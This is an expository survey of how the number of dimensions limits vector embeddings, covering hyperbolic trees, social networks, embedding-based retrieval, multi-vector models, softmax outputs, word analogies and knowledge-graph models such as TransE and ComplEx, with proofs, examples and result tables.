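The moss and weevil trees keep their distances almost perfectly with the extra precision. In ordinary 64-bit numbers, three of the four trees have some pairs that are off by a factor of 9 or more relative to others, and neural networks usually use even fewer bits. Trained embeddings do far worse than constructed ones. Nickel and Kiela's method, which pulls related points together and pushes unrelated ones apart, had a distortion of 44,350 on the moss tree. Van Spengler and Mettes concede that longer training and tuning would help, but they expect the gap to remain.

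Many applications only need to find the right neighbours, and Euclidean space does this better than its distortion suggests. De Sa and colleagues embedded an evolutionary tree of mosses with 344 nodes using a standard Euclidean method. The distances were off by 75% on average, but the embedding had a perfect precision score because each node's neighbours in the tree were still the points nearest to it.

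Results on WordNet depend heavily on the number of dimensions. *What Survives Composition* (Alvarado, 2026), a survey of hyperbolic networks, gives Nickel and Kiela's scores for predicting links held out of training. With five dimensions, hyperbolic embeddings had a mean average precision of 0.825 and Euclidean distance only 0.024, although a flat model that also learned a shift vector for the relation reached 0.545. In *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, Bansal and Benton (2021) repeated the experiments on reconstructing the known hierarchy and found that Euclidean embeddings did at least as well as hyperbolic ones once they had 50 dimensions. The argument about room predicts this, since a 50-dimensional ball has space for far more points than WordNet has nouns.

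Filling in missing parts of a hierarchy is harder than reproducing the known parts. In *Intrinsic Associative Memory on Riemannian Manifolds* (2026), a ten-dimensional hyperbolic embedding of all 82,115 WordNet noun concepts ranked the right answer 477th on average across 1,000 held-out relations. The mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of scores of 1 for a first place, ½ for a second and so on, was 0.098. These scores are not directly comparable with Nickel and Kiela's because the measure and training differ. Still, they show that embedding the known relations precisely does not ensure that the missing ones can be recovered.

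A hierarchy also has a direction, which neither distance nor cosine similarity can express. *Hierarchical Retrieval* (You, Jayaram and colleagues, 2025) gets round this in flat space by giving each item two vectors, one as a query and one as a document. Each document gets a random vector, and each query gets the sum of its ancestors' document vectors. Random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the query scores high with its own ancestors and close to zero with everything else. This provably works if the dimension is proportional to the depth of the hierarchy times the logarithm of the number of documents. On WordNet, however, embeddings from standard training found only 19% of distant ancestors. A second round of training on distant pairs alone raised this to 76%.

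When a hyperbolic model does perform better, the reason may be its training objective rather than its curvature. Such models are usually also trained to push general items towards the centre and specific ones outwards. Alvarado describes a study of four models that match images with captions. Removing the final step that maps their outputs into hyperbolic space barely changed their scores. Flat models trained with the same objective did about as well and arranged their items in similar layers, so the layers seem to have come from the objective. Curvature has a clear advantage when there are few dimensions and each is stored at high precision, but large neural networks tend to use hundreds or thousands of dimensions with few bits each.

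### Can a short vector capture a social network?

Social networks are sparse, since most people know only a few of the others, and full of triangles, since a person's friends tend to know each other. They are neither trees nor expanders. The dispute about them is whether short vectors can reproduce the links, meaning who knows whom, rather than the distances.

Seshadhri, Stolman and colleagues (2020) proved in *The impossibility of low rank representations for triangle-rich complex networks* that, under one common model, low-dimensional vectors cannot reproduce networks with many triangles among nodes that have few links. The model gives each node one vector, and the probability of a link between two nodes is the inner product of their vectors, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. If a network of n nodes is expected to have at least Δn triangles among nodes with at most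 c expected links each, the dimension must be at least n / log² n times a factor that depends only on Δ and c. The required dimension therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of nodes.

In the proof, many triangles require high-probability links, which require long vectors. But each node has few links in total, so its inner products with almost all the other nodes must be small. Only a high-dimensional space can contain a large number of long vectors with such small inner products.

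A vector model that produces exactly the links in 1,000 separate triangles needs at least 500 dimensions. If we choose one node from each triangle, no two of the chosen nodes share a link, so none of the inner products between their vectors can be positive. A space of d dimensions has room for at most 2d non-zero vectors with no positive inner products between them.

Seshadhri and colleagues found the same failure when they built 100-dimensional embeddings of several real networks and generated new networks from the embeddings. For a network of physicists linked by co-authorship, the generated versions had roughly the right total number of triangles but 100 to 1,000 times too few among people with few co-authors. Other ways to turn inner products into probabilities did no better, though the theorem does not cover them. Seshadhri and colleagues also noted that models based on distance might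 avoid this failure.

Chanpuriya and colleagues then showed that the theorem depends on the scoring rule. They gave each node two vectors, as many widely used methods already do, and scored a pair by the inner product of one node's first vector and the other's second. The 1,000 triangles then need only three dimensions. The triangles can be placed at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on along a line, with all three nodes of a triangle at the same position. A node at position u gets the first vector (2 − u², 2u, −1) and the second vector (1, u, u²), so the inner product for nodes at u and v is 2 − (u − v)². Within a triangle this is 2, which the cut-off turns into a link probability of 1. Between triangles it is −7 or less, which becomes a probability of 0.

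The saving has a drawback similar to the one in hyperbolic space. The last triangle is at position 2,997, so its vectors contain entries of almost 9 million alongside entries of 1. The three nodes in each triangle also have the same vectors, so the embedding reproduces every link but does not keep the nodes distinct. Tiny shifts in position would make them distinct without changing the links.

Chanpuriya and colleagues also proved that any network in which no node has more than c links can be represented exactly in 2c + 1 dimensions with two vectors per node. Real networks needed far fewer dimensions. *How Low Can You Go* (Nakis, Holm and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number further by linking two nodes whenever one's first vector is within a fixed distance of the other's second. The table gives the smallest dimension at which each search reproduced every link and every absence of a link.

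| Network | Inner product (Chanpuriya and colleagues) | Inner product (Nakis and colleagues) | Distance (Nakis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, citations in machine learning | 16 | 9 | 6 |
| Citeseer, citations in six fields | 16 | 9 | 6 |
| Co-authors in relativity | 16 | 10 | 8 |
| Co-authors in particle physics | 32 | 19 | 16 |
| Pubmed, citations on diabetes | 48 | 17 | 14 |

Most of the improvement comes from a finer search over the number of dimensions, since Chanpuriya and colleagues tried only multiples of 16. Nakis and colleagues proved that the distance rule itself can save at most two dimensions. A road network of Pennsylvania with about a million nodes fitted into 16 dimensions.

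The impossibility proof and the positive results are both correct for the models they cover. The proof assumes one vector per node and a clipped inner product, while the positive results allow more than one vector per node. *Implications of sparsity and high triangle density for graph representation learning* (2022) keeps one vector per node but removes the limit on dimension. Its vectors have infinitely many dimensions but lie on a curved surface of few dimensions.

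An exact fit may also mean only that a flexible enough model has memorised the links, since the bound of 2c + 1 holds for any network with few links per node, including a random one. Chanpuriya and colleagues tested this with random networks that had the same numbers of links per node as the real ones. A Facebook network needed 32 dimensions and its random version needed 96, so the embeddings do use some real structure. But in first experiments, the exact embeddings did poorly at classifying nodes, a task on which less exact embeddings often do well.

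### When the dimension is too small

Search engines and recommendation systems usually need only comparisons, such as whether a query is closer to one document than to another, rather than distances or complete sets of links. Arvanitakis and colleagues asked how many such comparisons remain correct when an embedding has fewer dimensions than the data require. Each triplet in their data means that item i is closer to j than to k, and an embedding's accuracy is the share of triplets it gets right. Placing the items at random on a line gets about half of them right.

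Accuracy can provably fall to almost one half when an embedding has too few dimensions. For every dimension D of at least 240 and every margin ε, there is a set of triplets that can be fully satisfied in D dimensions, but no embedding with fewer than cD dimensions satisfies more than a share of ½ + ε of them. The constant c depends only on ε and is proportional to ε².

The proof uses random triplets drawn from n items. The number of triplets is proportional to D × n, and in each one a coin flip decides which of two items is closer to the third. This few triplets rarely contradict each other, and with high probability some embedding in D dimensions satisfies all of them. But an embedding in d dimensions has only about d × n adjustable numbers. If d is much smaller than D, there are far more coin flips than adjustable numbers, and no embedding in d dimensions can match many more than half of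 the flips.

Arvanitakis and colleagues placed 1,000 points at random on a sphere in 128 to 1,024 dimensions, drew a million triplets from the true distances, and trained embeddings with 2 to 512 dimensions to satisfy them. Accuracy fell towards 50% only when the embedding dimension was a small fraction of the original. At 5% of the original dimension, their theory predicts an accuracy of about 72%, which agrees with their results. They cite similar measurements on real text embeddings, in which removing half of the dimensions reduced performance by less than 10% and removing more than about 90% made it drop quickly.

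The theorem is about a worst case in which the comparisons have no pattern. Real similarities have patterns that a short vector can capture, so the theorem does not imply that a given search engine is close to collapse. But it does rule out any general guarantee that a vector with, say, a hundredth of the necessary dimensions will still do somewhat better than chance. Arvanitakis and colleagues leave open what kinds of structure would restore such a guarantee.

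They also proved that finding a good embedding can be infeasible even when one exists. If all the triplets compare distances from the same item, only the order of the other items by distance matters. One dimension is then enough, and the task is to sort the items under partly contradictory instructions. Unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than about 50% accuracy in the worst case, even if some ordering satisfies nearly all the triplets. This result originally relied on the Unique Games Conjecture, then a long-standing open problem about the limits of approximation. OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, along with a version for the proof checker Lean, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The hardness result now assumes only that P ≠ NP.

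## How the number of dimensions limits ranking by similarity

A search engine built on embeddings computes a vector for every document in advance. A model called a query encoder turns each query into a vector, and the engine returns the k documents whose vectors have the largest inner products with the query vector. Such an engine works if, for each set of documents that somebody may want, some query vector ranks exactly those documents first.

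When embeddings have few dimensions, there are many sets of documents that no query ranks first. Suppose four documents lie on a circle around the origin, at north, east, south and west. A query vector pointing north-east ranks north and east first, but no query vector ranks north and south first. The scores of north and south always add up to zero, and so do those of east and west, so north and south can't both score higher than east and west. East and west can't both score higher than north and south either, so only four of the six pairs can rank first. If a third dimension is added, with north and south raised by one unit and east and west lowered by one, every pair ranks first for some query.

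### Counting the sets that can come out on top

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions it takes to make every set of k documents out of n retrievable. They gave all vectors length 1 and required a safety gap. For each set there must be a query vector that scores every document in the set at least 2γ higher than every document outside it. The number γ is called the margin. With C(n,k) for the number of possible sets, their result is

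d ≥ log C(n,k) / log(1 + 1/γ).

The proof works by counting how many query vectors fit into the space. Let S and T be two different sets with query vectors u and w. S contains some document a that T lacks, and T contains some document b that S lacks. The gap requires u·(a − b) ≥ 2γ and w·(b − a) ≥ 2γ. Adding these gives (u − w)·(a − b) ≥ 4γ. Since a and b have length 1, they are at most 2 apart, so u and w are at least 2γ apart.

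Balls of radius γ centered on the query vectors do not overlap, and they all lie inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ. In d dimensions, volume grows as the radius to the power d, so the large ball can hold at most (1 + 1/γ)^d small ones. Each set has its own small ball, so C(n,k) cannot exceed that number, and taking logarithms gives the result.

For 1,000 documents and sets of 10, the number of possible sets is about 2.6 × 10²³, and its natural logarithm is 53.9. With γ = 0.1, the denominator is log 11, or 2.40. Dividing gives 22.5, so at least 23 dimensions are necessary. For a million documents, the minimum is 52 with sets of 10 and 3,296 with sets of 1,000. For a billion documents with sets of 1,000, it is 6,177, which is more than the 4,096 dimensions of the largest embeddings in research use.

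The proof gives only a minimum, and more dimensions may be needed. To test how many documents a given number of dimensions can handle, Weller and colleagues left out text and language models and directly optimised a separate vector for each document and query. The goal was for every pair of documents to rank as the top two for its own query. They added documents until the optimiser failed, which happened at 36 documents with 10 dimensions, 120 with 20, and 626 with 45. A cubic curve fits these points closely, and extending it puts the limit at about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. Weller and colleagues took this as the best case for any embedding model, since a real model also has to work out its vectors from text.

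Queries with logical operators can connect documents that have little in common, although nobody needs every possible combination of documents. For example, QUEST, a test collection with 325,000 documents, includes the query "Novels from 1849 or George Sand novels". Users can join two other categories in the same way, and QUEST's 3,357 queries cover a tiny fraction of the roughly 10⁹² possible sets of 20 documents.

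### A test made of likes and dislikes

To test the theory on real models, Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that an invented person likes, such as Hawaiian pizza and sports cars. Each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes one particular thing, and exactly two people do. The answers all come from the same 46 people, and the queries cover nearly all of the 1,035 possible pairs. A smaller version contains only those 46 people's documents.

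The table gives the results as recall@k, the percentage of the relevant documents that rank in the top k. In the small version, picking 20 documents at random would give a recall@20 of 43%.

| System | Numbers per document | All 50,000: recall@100 | Only 46: recall@2 | Only 46: recall@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 18.9 | 54.3 | 97.7 |
| GritLM | 4,096 | 12.9 | 38.4 | 90.5 |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 10.0 | 33.7 | 87.9 |
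| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 4.8 | 19.0 | 73.8 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 54.8 | 83.5 | 99.1 |
| BM25 (keyword search) | one per vocabulary word | 93.6 | 97.8 | 100.0 |

None of the models with a single vector per document reached 20% on the full collection, even with 100 results in which to find two documents. BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores documents by the query words they contain, came close to a perfect score. It can be seen as using a very long vector with a separate entry for each word, which helps only when the words match. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small collection with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25 lost more than 89% of its score and Qwen3 Embedding lost 39%.

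The queries are easy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, received all 46 documents and all 1,000 queries in one prompt and answered every query correctly. It reads queries and documents together, so it doesn't have to represent each one as a single vector. This method is too slow for searching millions of documents, but it can re-sort a short list found by a faster one.

Longer vectors scored higher on LIMIT, which Weller and colleagues read as the effect of dimension, but they conceded that something else must also be wrong. Their own free vectors could retrieve any pair of 46 documents with 12 dimensions, and the models in the table have thousands. The team ruled out unfamiliar material as the explanation, because training a model on similar queries about other items raised its recall@10 to 2.8% at most. Training on the test queries themselves gave nearly perfect scores.

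### Five dimensions, if the margin can be tiny

A yes/no table can record which documents are relevant to each query. The table's sign rank is the smallest dimension in which query and document vectors can have a positive inner product for every yes and a negative one for every no. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) presents a 1985 construction by Alon, Frankl and Rödl, which shows that the sign rank is at most 2k + 1 if each query has at most k relevant documents. This matches the bound for networks with at most k links per node. If every set of k documents is the full set of relevant documents for some query, and there are at least 3k + 1 documents, 2k + 1 is also the minimum. If each query has two relevant documents, five dimensions are therefore enough for a billion documents.

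As in the example of the 1,000 triangles, the inner products are values of a polynomial. Document number t gets the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴), and the entries of the query vector are the polynomial's coefficients. To retrieve documents 3 and 7, the polynomial must be positive at 3 and 7 and negative at every other whole number. One such polynomial is −(t − 2.5)(t − 3.5)(t − 6.5)(t − 7.5), which equals about 3.9 at both 3 and 7, −14 at 5 and −134 at 1. A polynomial of degree 4 can change sign four times, which is enough to separate any two documents from the rest. Scaling the vectors to length 1 does not change the signs.

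The drawback of this construction is its small margin. Bangachev and colleagues calculated that a version with evenly spaced points guarantees a margin of at least (2n)^(−2k) × (2k)^(−1/4), which is about 10⁻⁸ for pairs drawn from 46 documents. Ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1 are spaced more widely than that, so rounding alone could scramble the ranking. Five dimensions are therefore enough for this construction only if the coordinates are extremely precise, as with the numbers that store long bit strings or large trees. Other vectors in five dimensions may do better, since the sphere-packing bound rules out only margins above 0.33.

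The dimension needed for a good margin matters more in practice. Even with unlimited dimensions, a table with every set of k documents allows a margin of only about 1/(2√k). Bangachev and colleagues proved that a dimension of order k log(n/k) is necessary and sufficient to reach a margin of that size. This dimension grows only logarithmically with the number of documents, so for small k, going from a million documents to a trillion roughly doubles it. This helps explain why DPR, an early search model with 768 dimensions, could search 20 million passages successfully.

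The proof that so few dimensions suffice starts from vectors with the best margin m in a space of any size. For a given query, the proof flips the sign of every irrelevant document's vector. A query vector with margin m exists exactly when every weighted average of the resulting vectors has length at least m. So if the document vectors are mapped to fewer dimensions in a way that approximately preserves the lengths of these averages, suitable query vectors still exist. There are infinitely many averages, but each is close to a plain average of about 1/m² of the vectors. That leaves at most (2n) to the power 1/m² lengths to preserve, up to a constant in the exponent. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, the dimension need only grow with the logarithm of that count. A dimension of order log n / m² therefore suffices, which is of order k log n when m is of order 1/√k.

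The best possible margin for sets of 100 is about 0.05, so no number of dimensions gives all of them a margin of 0.1. That margin is also impossible for sets of 1,000, so the minimum of 3,296 dimensions calculated for them would not be enough. A system that returns large sets has to accept a smaller margin.

Bangachev and colleagues also repeated the free-vector experiment, with up to 240 documents, and compared two training objectives. InfoNCE, the objective that Weller and colleagues had used, makes each relevant document compete with all the other documents. In the version that Bangachev and colleagues tested, these include the query's other relevant document, so a correct ranking can still incur a large penalty if the two relevant documents have unequal scores. The sigmoid objective treats each query and document as a separate yes/no question. The necessary dimension grew with the number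 of documents under InfoNCE, much as before, but stayed close to five under the sigmoid objective, which also gave larger margins. The breaking points that Weller and colleagues extrapolated therefore result from how they optimised the vectors, and free vectors can do far better. The experiment didn't test whether the sigmoid objective also helps models that have to read text.

Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026, *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*) trained search models from two families with embeddings of 32 to 28,672 numbers. On tests that resembled the training data, quality improved smoothly with dimension, following a power law with diminishing returns. On legal questions and searches for scientific papers, which differ from the training data, the pattern was less regular, and longer embeddings did worse on some tasks. Geometry alone does not explain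 the worse results, since a longer vector can hold anything a shorter one can.

### Good document vectors and poor query vectors

A direct way to test whether geometry limits retrieval is to keep the document vectors fixed and use the known relevant documents to calculate the best vector for each query. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (Wikum, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) does this for 20 test collections and two embedding models, with 768 and 2,560 dimensions. The method looks for a query vector that scores each relevant document above each irrelevant one. The recall it reaches is achievable with those document vectors, though the maximum may be higher. The paper then compares this recall with that of real query encoders, before and after further training on 70% of the queries in most collections.

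The table shows some of their results for the larger model, Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Recall here counts only as many top results as the query has relevant documents.

| Collection | Ceiling | Before training | After training, on training queries | After training, on new queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMIT | 100% | 2% | 100% | 7% |
| Biology questions | 95% | 7% | 97% | 19% |
| Programming problems (LeetCode) | 100% | 6% | 100% | 12% |
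| Scientific claims (SciFact) | 100% | 63% | 100% | 77% |
| Duplicate questions (Quora) | 98% | 77% | 94% | 77% |
| Covid-19 papers (TREC-COVID) | 74% | 48% | 58% | 47% |

On most collections the ceiling was above 95%, even for the smaller model, while the trained encoders rarely got past 50% on new queries. They fitted their training queries almost perfectly but failed to generalise. This is especially clear on LIMIT, where all 46 relevant documents had appeared in training.

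Random document vectors would also have ceilings near 100%. If any five of 400,000 random vectors of length 1 with 2,560 entries are chosen as the relevant ones, and the query vector points along their sum, each of the five scores about 0.45, while the best of the others scores about 0.10. A ceiling near 100% therefore shows that the vectors are well spread out and that the dimension is sufficient, but not that the documents are arranged in a way that a query's wording could predict. Without such an arrangement, an encoder has to memorise where each answer is.

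Having too few dimensions is plausibly part of the problem in the Covid collection. Its queries have an average of 494 relevant documents among 171,000. With k = 494 and n = 171,000, k log(n/k) is about 2,900, more dimensions than either model has. This comparison is rough because the theorem covers every possible set and doesn't specify a constant factor, but the ceiling did fall to 49% with 768 dimensions and 74% with 2,560.

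Wikum and colleagues also proved that a good query encoder can be extremely hard to learn even when one exists. In their argument, a query is a list of which keywords are present, and each document has a code of a few bits. A hidden rule assigns the query a code, and the relevant documents are those whose codes differ from it in at most a few bits. Each bit of the query's code is a parity, which is 0 if the query contains an even number of keywords from some hidden group and 1 if it contains an odd number. If the group for one bit is "waterproof" and "insulated", a search for a waterproof insulated jacket gets 0 because it contains both words, and a search for a lightweight waterproof jacket gets 1 because it contains only one. Changing a single word can flip several bits at once and lead to entirely different documents.

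If each document's vector has an entry of 1 or −1 for each bit of its code, a query vector built the same way from the query's code ranks the documents perfectly. A small neural network with one hidden layer can compute that vector. The difficulty is finding the hidden rule. Wikum and colleagues considered learners that see the training data only through approximate averages, which under certain conditions include learners trained by gradient descent on small batches. They constructed a huge family of rules in which any two agree on a random query no more often than chance, so a learner that is in some sense close to the right rule gets no sign that it is close.

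Each average can eliminate only a limited number of rules. With 300 keywords, 1,024 documents and an error of 0.01, the family contains about 10²⁷ rules and each average eliminates at most about 10⁷, so doing better than random guessing takes on the order of 10²⁰ averages.

The hardness result applies only to programs that learn from averages. A program that examines individual examples can treat them as equations and, in the case above, recover the rule from about 600 of them by elimination, as in school algebra. Ordinary searches also differ from parities, since two queries with a word in common usually call for related documents. The theorem shows that a learning barrier is possible, but Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that their task is contrived and that better training might close the gaps they measured. LIMIT's own rule can be learned, since GTE-ModernColBERT, which keeps one vector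 per token, reached 99.8% on LIMIT's new queries after the same kind of training.

### What several vectors per text can express

GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model. To score a document, it compares each token vector of the query with all the token vectors of the document, keeps the highest inner product, and averages these maxima over the query. If the query asks who likes apples, its vector for "apples" can match the corresponding vector in the document directly, however many other things the document lists. A single-vector model has to encode all of a person's likes in the same numbers.

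Jayaram (2026) proved in *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* that a single vector with as many numbers in total can't always reproduce a multi-vector model's scores. If documents have up to m vectors each, single vectors that reproduce all the scores to within ε can need a dimension of at least (ε²m)^(c/ε), for some constant c > 0. Storing the m vectors of a document in Jayaram's example takes only 2m² numbers.

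In that example, a document is a string of m bits with one vector for each bit, and a query contains guesses for the bits at k positions. The multi-vector score is 1/√k if at least one guess is right and 0 otherwise. An inner product adds up evidence, so it tends to keep rising with the number of right guesses. It needs so many dimensions because it has to closely approximate a score that stops rising after the first right guess.

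But a search engine only needs to put documents in the right order. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) showed that in Jayaram's example, single vectors with one dimension per bit rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one. Counting correct guesses is enough, because relevant documents have at least one and irrelevant documents have none.

Agarwal and colleagues then proved that single vectors can need far more dimensions than multi-vector representations to rank items correctly. Their proof uses queries that combine "and" and "or". For example, a shopper might want a jacket that is red or orange, and wool or fleece, and cheap or discounted. A multi-vector query can use one vector per condition. Taking the maximum handles the "or", because one match is enough, and averaging handles the "and", because a single unmet condition lowers the score.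 Simply counting matches fails, because a product that meets one condition in several ways and misses another can have as many matches as a product that meets them all. For m conditions with 4m² alternatives each, they proved that a single-vector scheme can rank correctly only if its dimension grows exponentially with m, while the size of the multi-vector representation grows only as m⁶.

The theorem's proof uses documents with about 772 million yes/no attributes each, even for queries with only two conditions, so it is a poor guide to when a real shop would notice the difference. To measure the difference on a more realistic scale, Agarwal and colleagues built ANDOR, a test with 50,000 products and queries of this and/or form. Multi-vector models found 2 to 10 times as many of the right products as single-vector models without special training, and about twice as many after training on the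 task. The gap persisted in Jina v4, which produces both kinds of embedding from the same network, so differences between the underlying models cannot explain it.

Agarwal and colleagues present ANDOR as harder than LIMIT because, they say, training on the task closes much of the gap on LIMIT. That is hard to reconcile with the 7% that Wikum and colleagues measured for a trained single-vector model on new LIMIT queries. How much training helps may depend heavily on how it is set up.

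### The same limit in a language model's output

A language model uses the same operation to choose its next word. Every token in the vocabulary has an output vector, and the token's score is the inner product of that vector with the current hidden state. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The hidden state acts as the query and the tokens as the documents. When a context is ambiguous, several tokens should score highest together, but this may be impossible for some combinations of tokens.

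The four documents on the circle illustrate this limit. If the output vectors of four tokens form a parallelogram, the two vectors at opposite corners have the same sum as the other two. Every hidden state then gives both pairs the same total score, so the two tokens in one pair can never both outrank the two in the other. Radon's theorem, which Killingback and colleagues cite as a limit on search, generalises this to any dimension. Any d + 2 points in d dimensions can be split into two groups so that some weighted average of one group equals some weighted average of the other, and no inner product can then rank all of one group above all of the other. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 dimensions and 128,256 tokens, so every collection of 4,098 tokens contains a group that the model can never rank above the rest of the collection.

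It may still be able to handle many alternatives. If the output vectors lay on the polynomial curve from the sign-rank construction, then for any set of up to 2,047 tokens, some hidden state would score those tokens above all the others. But training doesn't arrange the vectors for that purpose, and the chosen tokens must also score far above the rest to get most of the probability. For ten equally likely tokens to share 99% of the probability, each must score about 14 points higher than the other 128,246, assuming the others all score the same. Many models, including Llama, rescale the hidden state just before this step, so they cannot widen a small gap by making the hidden state longer.

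## Relations between pairs of things: analogies and knowledge graphs

A search engine handles one relation, between a query and a relevant document. Most knowledge involves many relations, such as "is the capital of", "is the mother of" and "is a kind of", and a similarity score cannot distinguish them. The simplest way to represent a specific relation is as the difference between two vectors. In many sets of word embeddings, "king" minus "man" is roughly equal to "queen" minus "woman". The vector king − man + woman is therefore close to "queen", and the four vectors roughly form a parallelogram.

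The psychologists Rumelhart and Abrahamson proposed in 1973 that people solve analogies in this way, and tested the idea on a small set of animal words. Their proposal got little attention until 2013, when Mikolov and colleagues found parallelograms in word2vec embeddings, although nobody had trained the program on analogies.

### Why co-occurrence statistics produce parallelograms

Word2vec learns only which words occur near each other, so the parallelograms must come from those statistics. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that its vectors approximate a table of pointwise mutual information (PMI), apart from a constant shift. The table has a row for every word w and a column for every context word c, and each entry is

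PMI(w, c) = log ( p(c | w) / p(c) ),

where p(c | w) is the probability of finding c near w and p(c) is the overall frequency of c. Allen, Balažević and Hospedales (2019), in *On Understanding Knowledge Graph Representation*, explain analogies through the differences between rows of this table. Subtracting the row for "man" from the row for "king" cancels p(c) and leaves log ( p(c | king) / p(c | man) ).

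Suppose "crown" has a probability of 0.0001 near "man", 0.0002 near "woman", 0.005 near "king" and 0.01 near "queen". The probability rises by 0.0049 from "man" to "king" and by 0.0098 from "woman" to "queen", but both increases are 50-fold. Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal differences, so if each word has a row of log probabilities, the entry for "crown" rises by log 50, or about 3.9, in both pairs. If the ratios match for every context word, the four rows form an exact parallelogram. Word2vec compresses each row to a few hundred numbers, and a compression that is close to linear keeps equal differences roughly equal.

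Real ratios don't match perfectly, because "queen" also occurs near "bee". These mismatches and certain statistical dependences between the words add errors to the parallelogram.

On this account, an offset represents a change of context. Going from "man" to "king" or from "woman" to "queen" adds a royal context. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (Allen, 2022) gives a similar example in which "US" plus "currency" lands near "dollar". Allen and colleagues note that relations of this kind are strictly one-to-one, because adding a fixed offset to a word gives a single point.

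### Where the offset fails

Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (*Parallelograms revisited*, 2020) compared the parallelogram rule with the answers people give. They collected about 30 responses to each of 858 questions such as "answer is to riddle as key is to what?". They ranked the whole vocabulary by closeness to the point the rule predicts and checked where the human answers fell. For comparison, they also ranked words by similarity to the third word alone, which can find "lock" from "key" without any information about the relation.

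The simpler rule did slightly better. When the two rules ranked a human answer differently, the simpler one ranked it higher in 54% of cases with word2vec and 57% with GloVe, another set of word embeddings. The rules did about equally well on the most popular answer to each question. Much of the apparent success with analogies therefore comes from similarity, and using the difference between the first pair of words adds little.

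People may fall back on similarity because it is easier to judge, so Peterson and colleagues also had 665 people rate directly how alike the relations in two word pairs were. The cosine between the difference vectors predicted the ratings well for pairs like farmer and tractor, but not at all for synonyms (car and auto) or opposites (old and young). One would expect this from the geometry, because synonyms have nearly the same vector, so their difference is mostly noise, and the second words in pairs like "old, young" and "smooth, rough" share nothing that the first words lack. The ratings also violated symmetry and the triangle inequality, two rules that every distance obeys, so no distance between difference vectors can reproduce them exactly.

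Relations with several answers cause a different problem. Gupta, Boleda and Padó (2017), in *Distributed Prediction of Relations for Entities*, used word2vec vectors to predict facts about named entities in Freebase, a large database. One model added the relation's average offset to the entity's vector, and the other was a small neural network. The network's mean reciprocal rank was 0.22, compared with 0.14 for the offset and 0.06 for always guessing the most frequent answers. The network scored 0.77 on the continent of a country, which has one answer, and 0.01 on a country's disputed territories. In all seven subject areas, relations with more answers per entity tended to score lower, though the correlations were modest (−0.15 to −0.35).

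Gupta and colleagues attribute this to averaging. A model trained with all fifty states as correct answers for the United States learns to predict a point in the middle of them, which may not be near any state. Some one-to-one relations were also hard to predict. A country's former currency appears in phrases like "used to pay with", and word2vec cannot learn this pattern because it ignores the order of nearby words.

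### Learning a shift for each relation

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts in the form (head, relation, tail), such as (Nairobi, capital of, Kenya). Such collections are incomplete, so researchers train embeddings on the known facts to predict missing ones, a task called link prediction. TransE, which Bordes and colleagues introduced in 2013, makes the word2vec offset an explicit goal. It learns a vector for every entity and every relation so that

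head + relation ≈ tail.

The smaller the distance between the two sides, the more plausible the fact. The vectors start out random, and training adjusts them until the distance is smaller for true facts than for false ones by a set margin.

TransE cannot exactly represent a symmetric relation, such as "is a cousin of", between two different things. Suppose Alice and Bob are cousins with vectors a and b, and r is the vector for the relation. TransE then requires a + r = b and b + r = a. Adding the equations gives 2r = 0, so r is zero and a equals b. Allowing some error does not help much. If the two facts miss by e₁ and e₂, then 2r = e₁ + e₂, so r is no longer than the larger error. The false claim that Alice is her own cousin misses by r, so it fits at least as well as one of the true facts.

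TransE also fails when one head has two tails. If Anne is the mother of Bob and Chris, then Anne + r = Bob and Anne + r = Chris, so Bob and Chris have the same vector. TransE would then make the same predictions for both in every other relation, such as spouse and employer.

TransE handles chains of relations well because shifts can be added together. If the vector for "uncle" is the sum of those for "mother" and "brother", the model can infer that your mother's brother is your uncle. But sums don't depend on order, so the model must also infer that your brother's mother is your uncle, as Schockaert pointed out in the 2026 keynote lecture *Geometric Representations of Relational Knowledge for Neuro-symbolic Reasoning*.

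### Rotations, products and boxes

Later models replaced the shift with other operations. Ceylan (2022), in *Knowledge Graph Embedding Models*, works through the best known of them.

RotatE represents each entity by a list of points in a plane and each relation by a list of angles, one for each point. A fact is plausible if rotating the head's points by these angles brings them close to the tail's. Half a turn can represent "cousin of", since it takes Alice's points to Bob's and Bob's back to Alice's while keeping them apart. A seventh of a turn takes each weekday to the next and returns to the start after seven steps, which no shift can do. But a rotation still takes each head to only one place, so Anne's two sons must coincide, as must Alice's cousins if she has more than one.

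ComplEx is a bilinear model, which scores a fact by multiplying vectors instead of moving them. The first bilinear model, RESCAL, gives each relation a d × d table of weights M and computes hᵀMt. This multiplies every entry of the head h by every entry of the tail t and by the matching weight, then adds up the results. DistMult reduces the d² weights per relation to the d weights on the diagonal, but then swapping head and tail never changes the score, so "Nairobi is the capital of Kenya" and "Kenya is the capital of Nairobi" get the same score.

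ComplEx keeps the d weights and removes the symmetry by using complex numbers, which include i, the square root of −1. It reverses the sign of the tail's imaginary part, multiplies the head, relation and tail, and takes the real part of the result as the score. For example, suppose each vector has one entry, and the head is 1, the relation i and the tail i. The score is the real part of 1 × i × (−i), which is 1. Swapping the head and tail gives the real part of i × i × 1, which is −1. If the relation is a real number, the score is symmetric.

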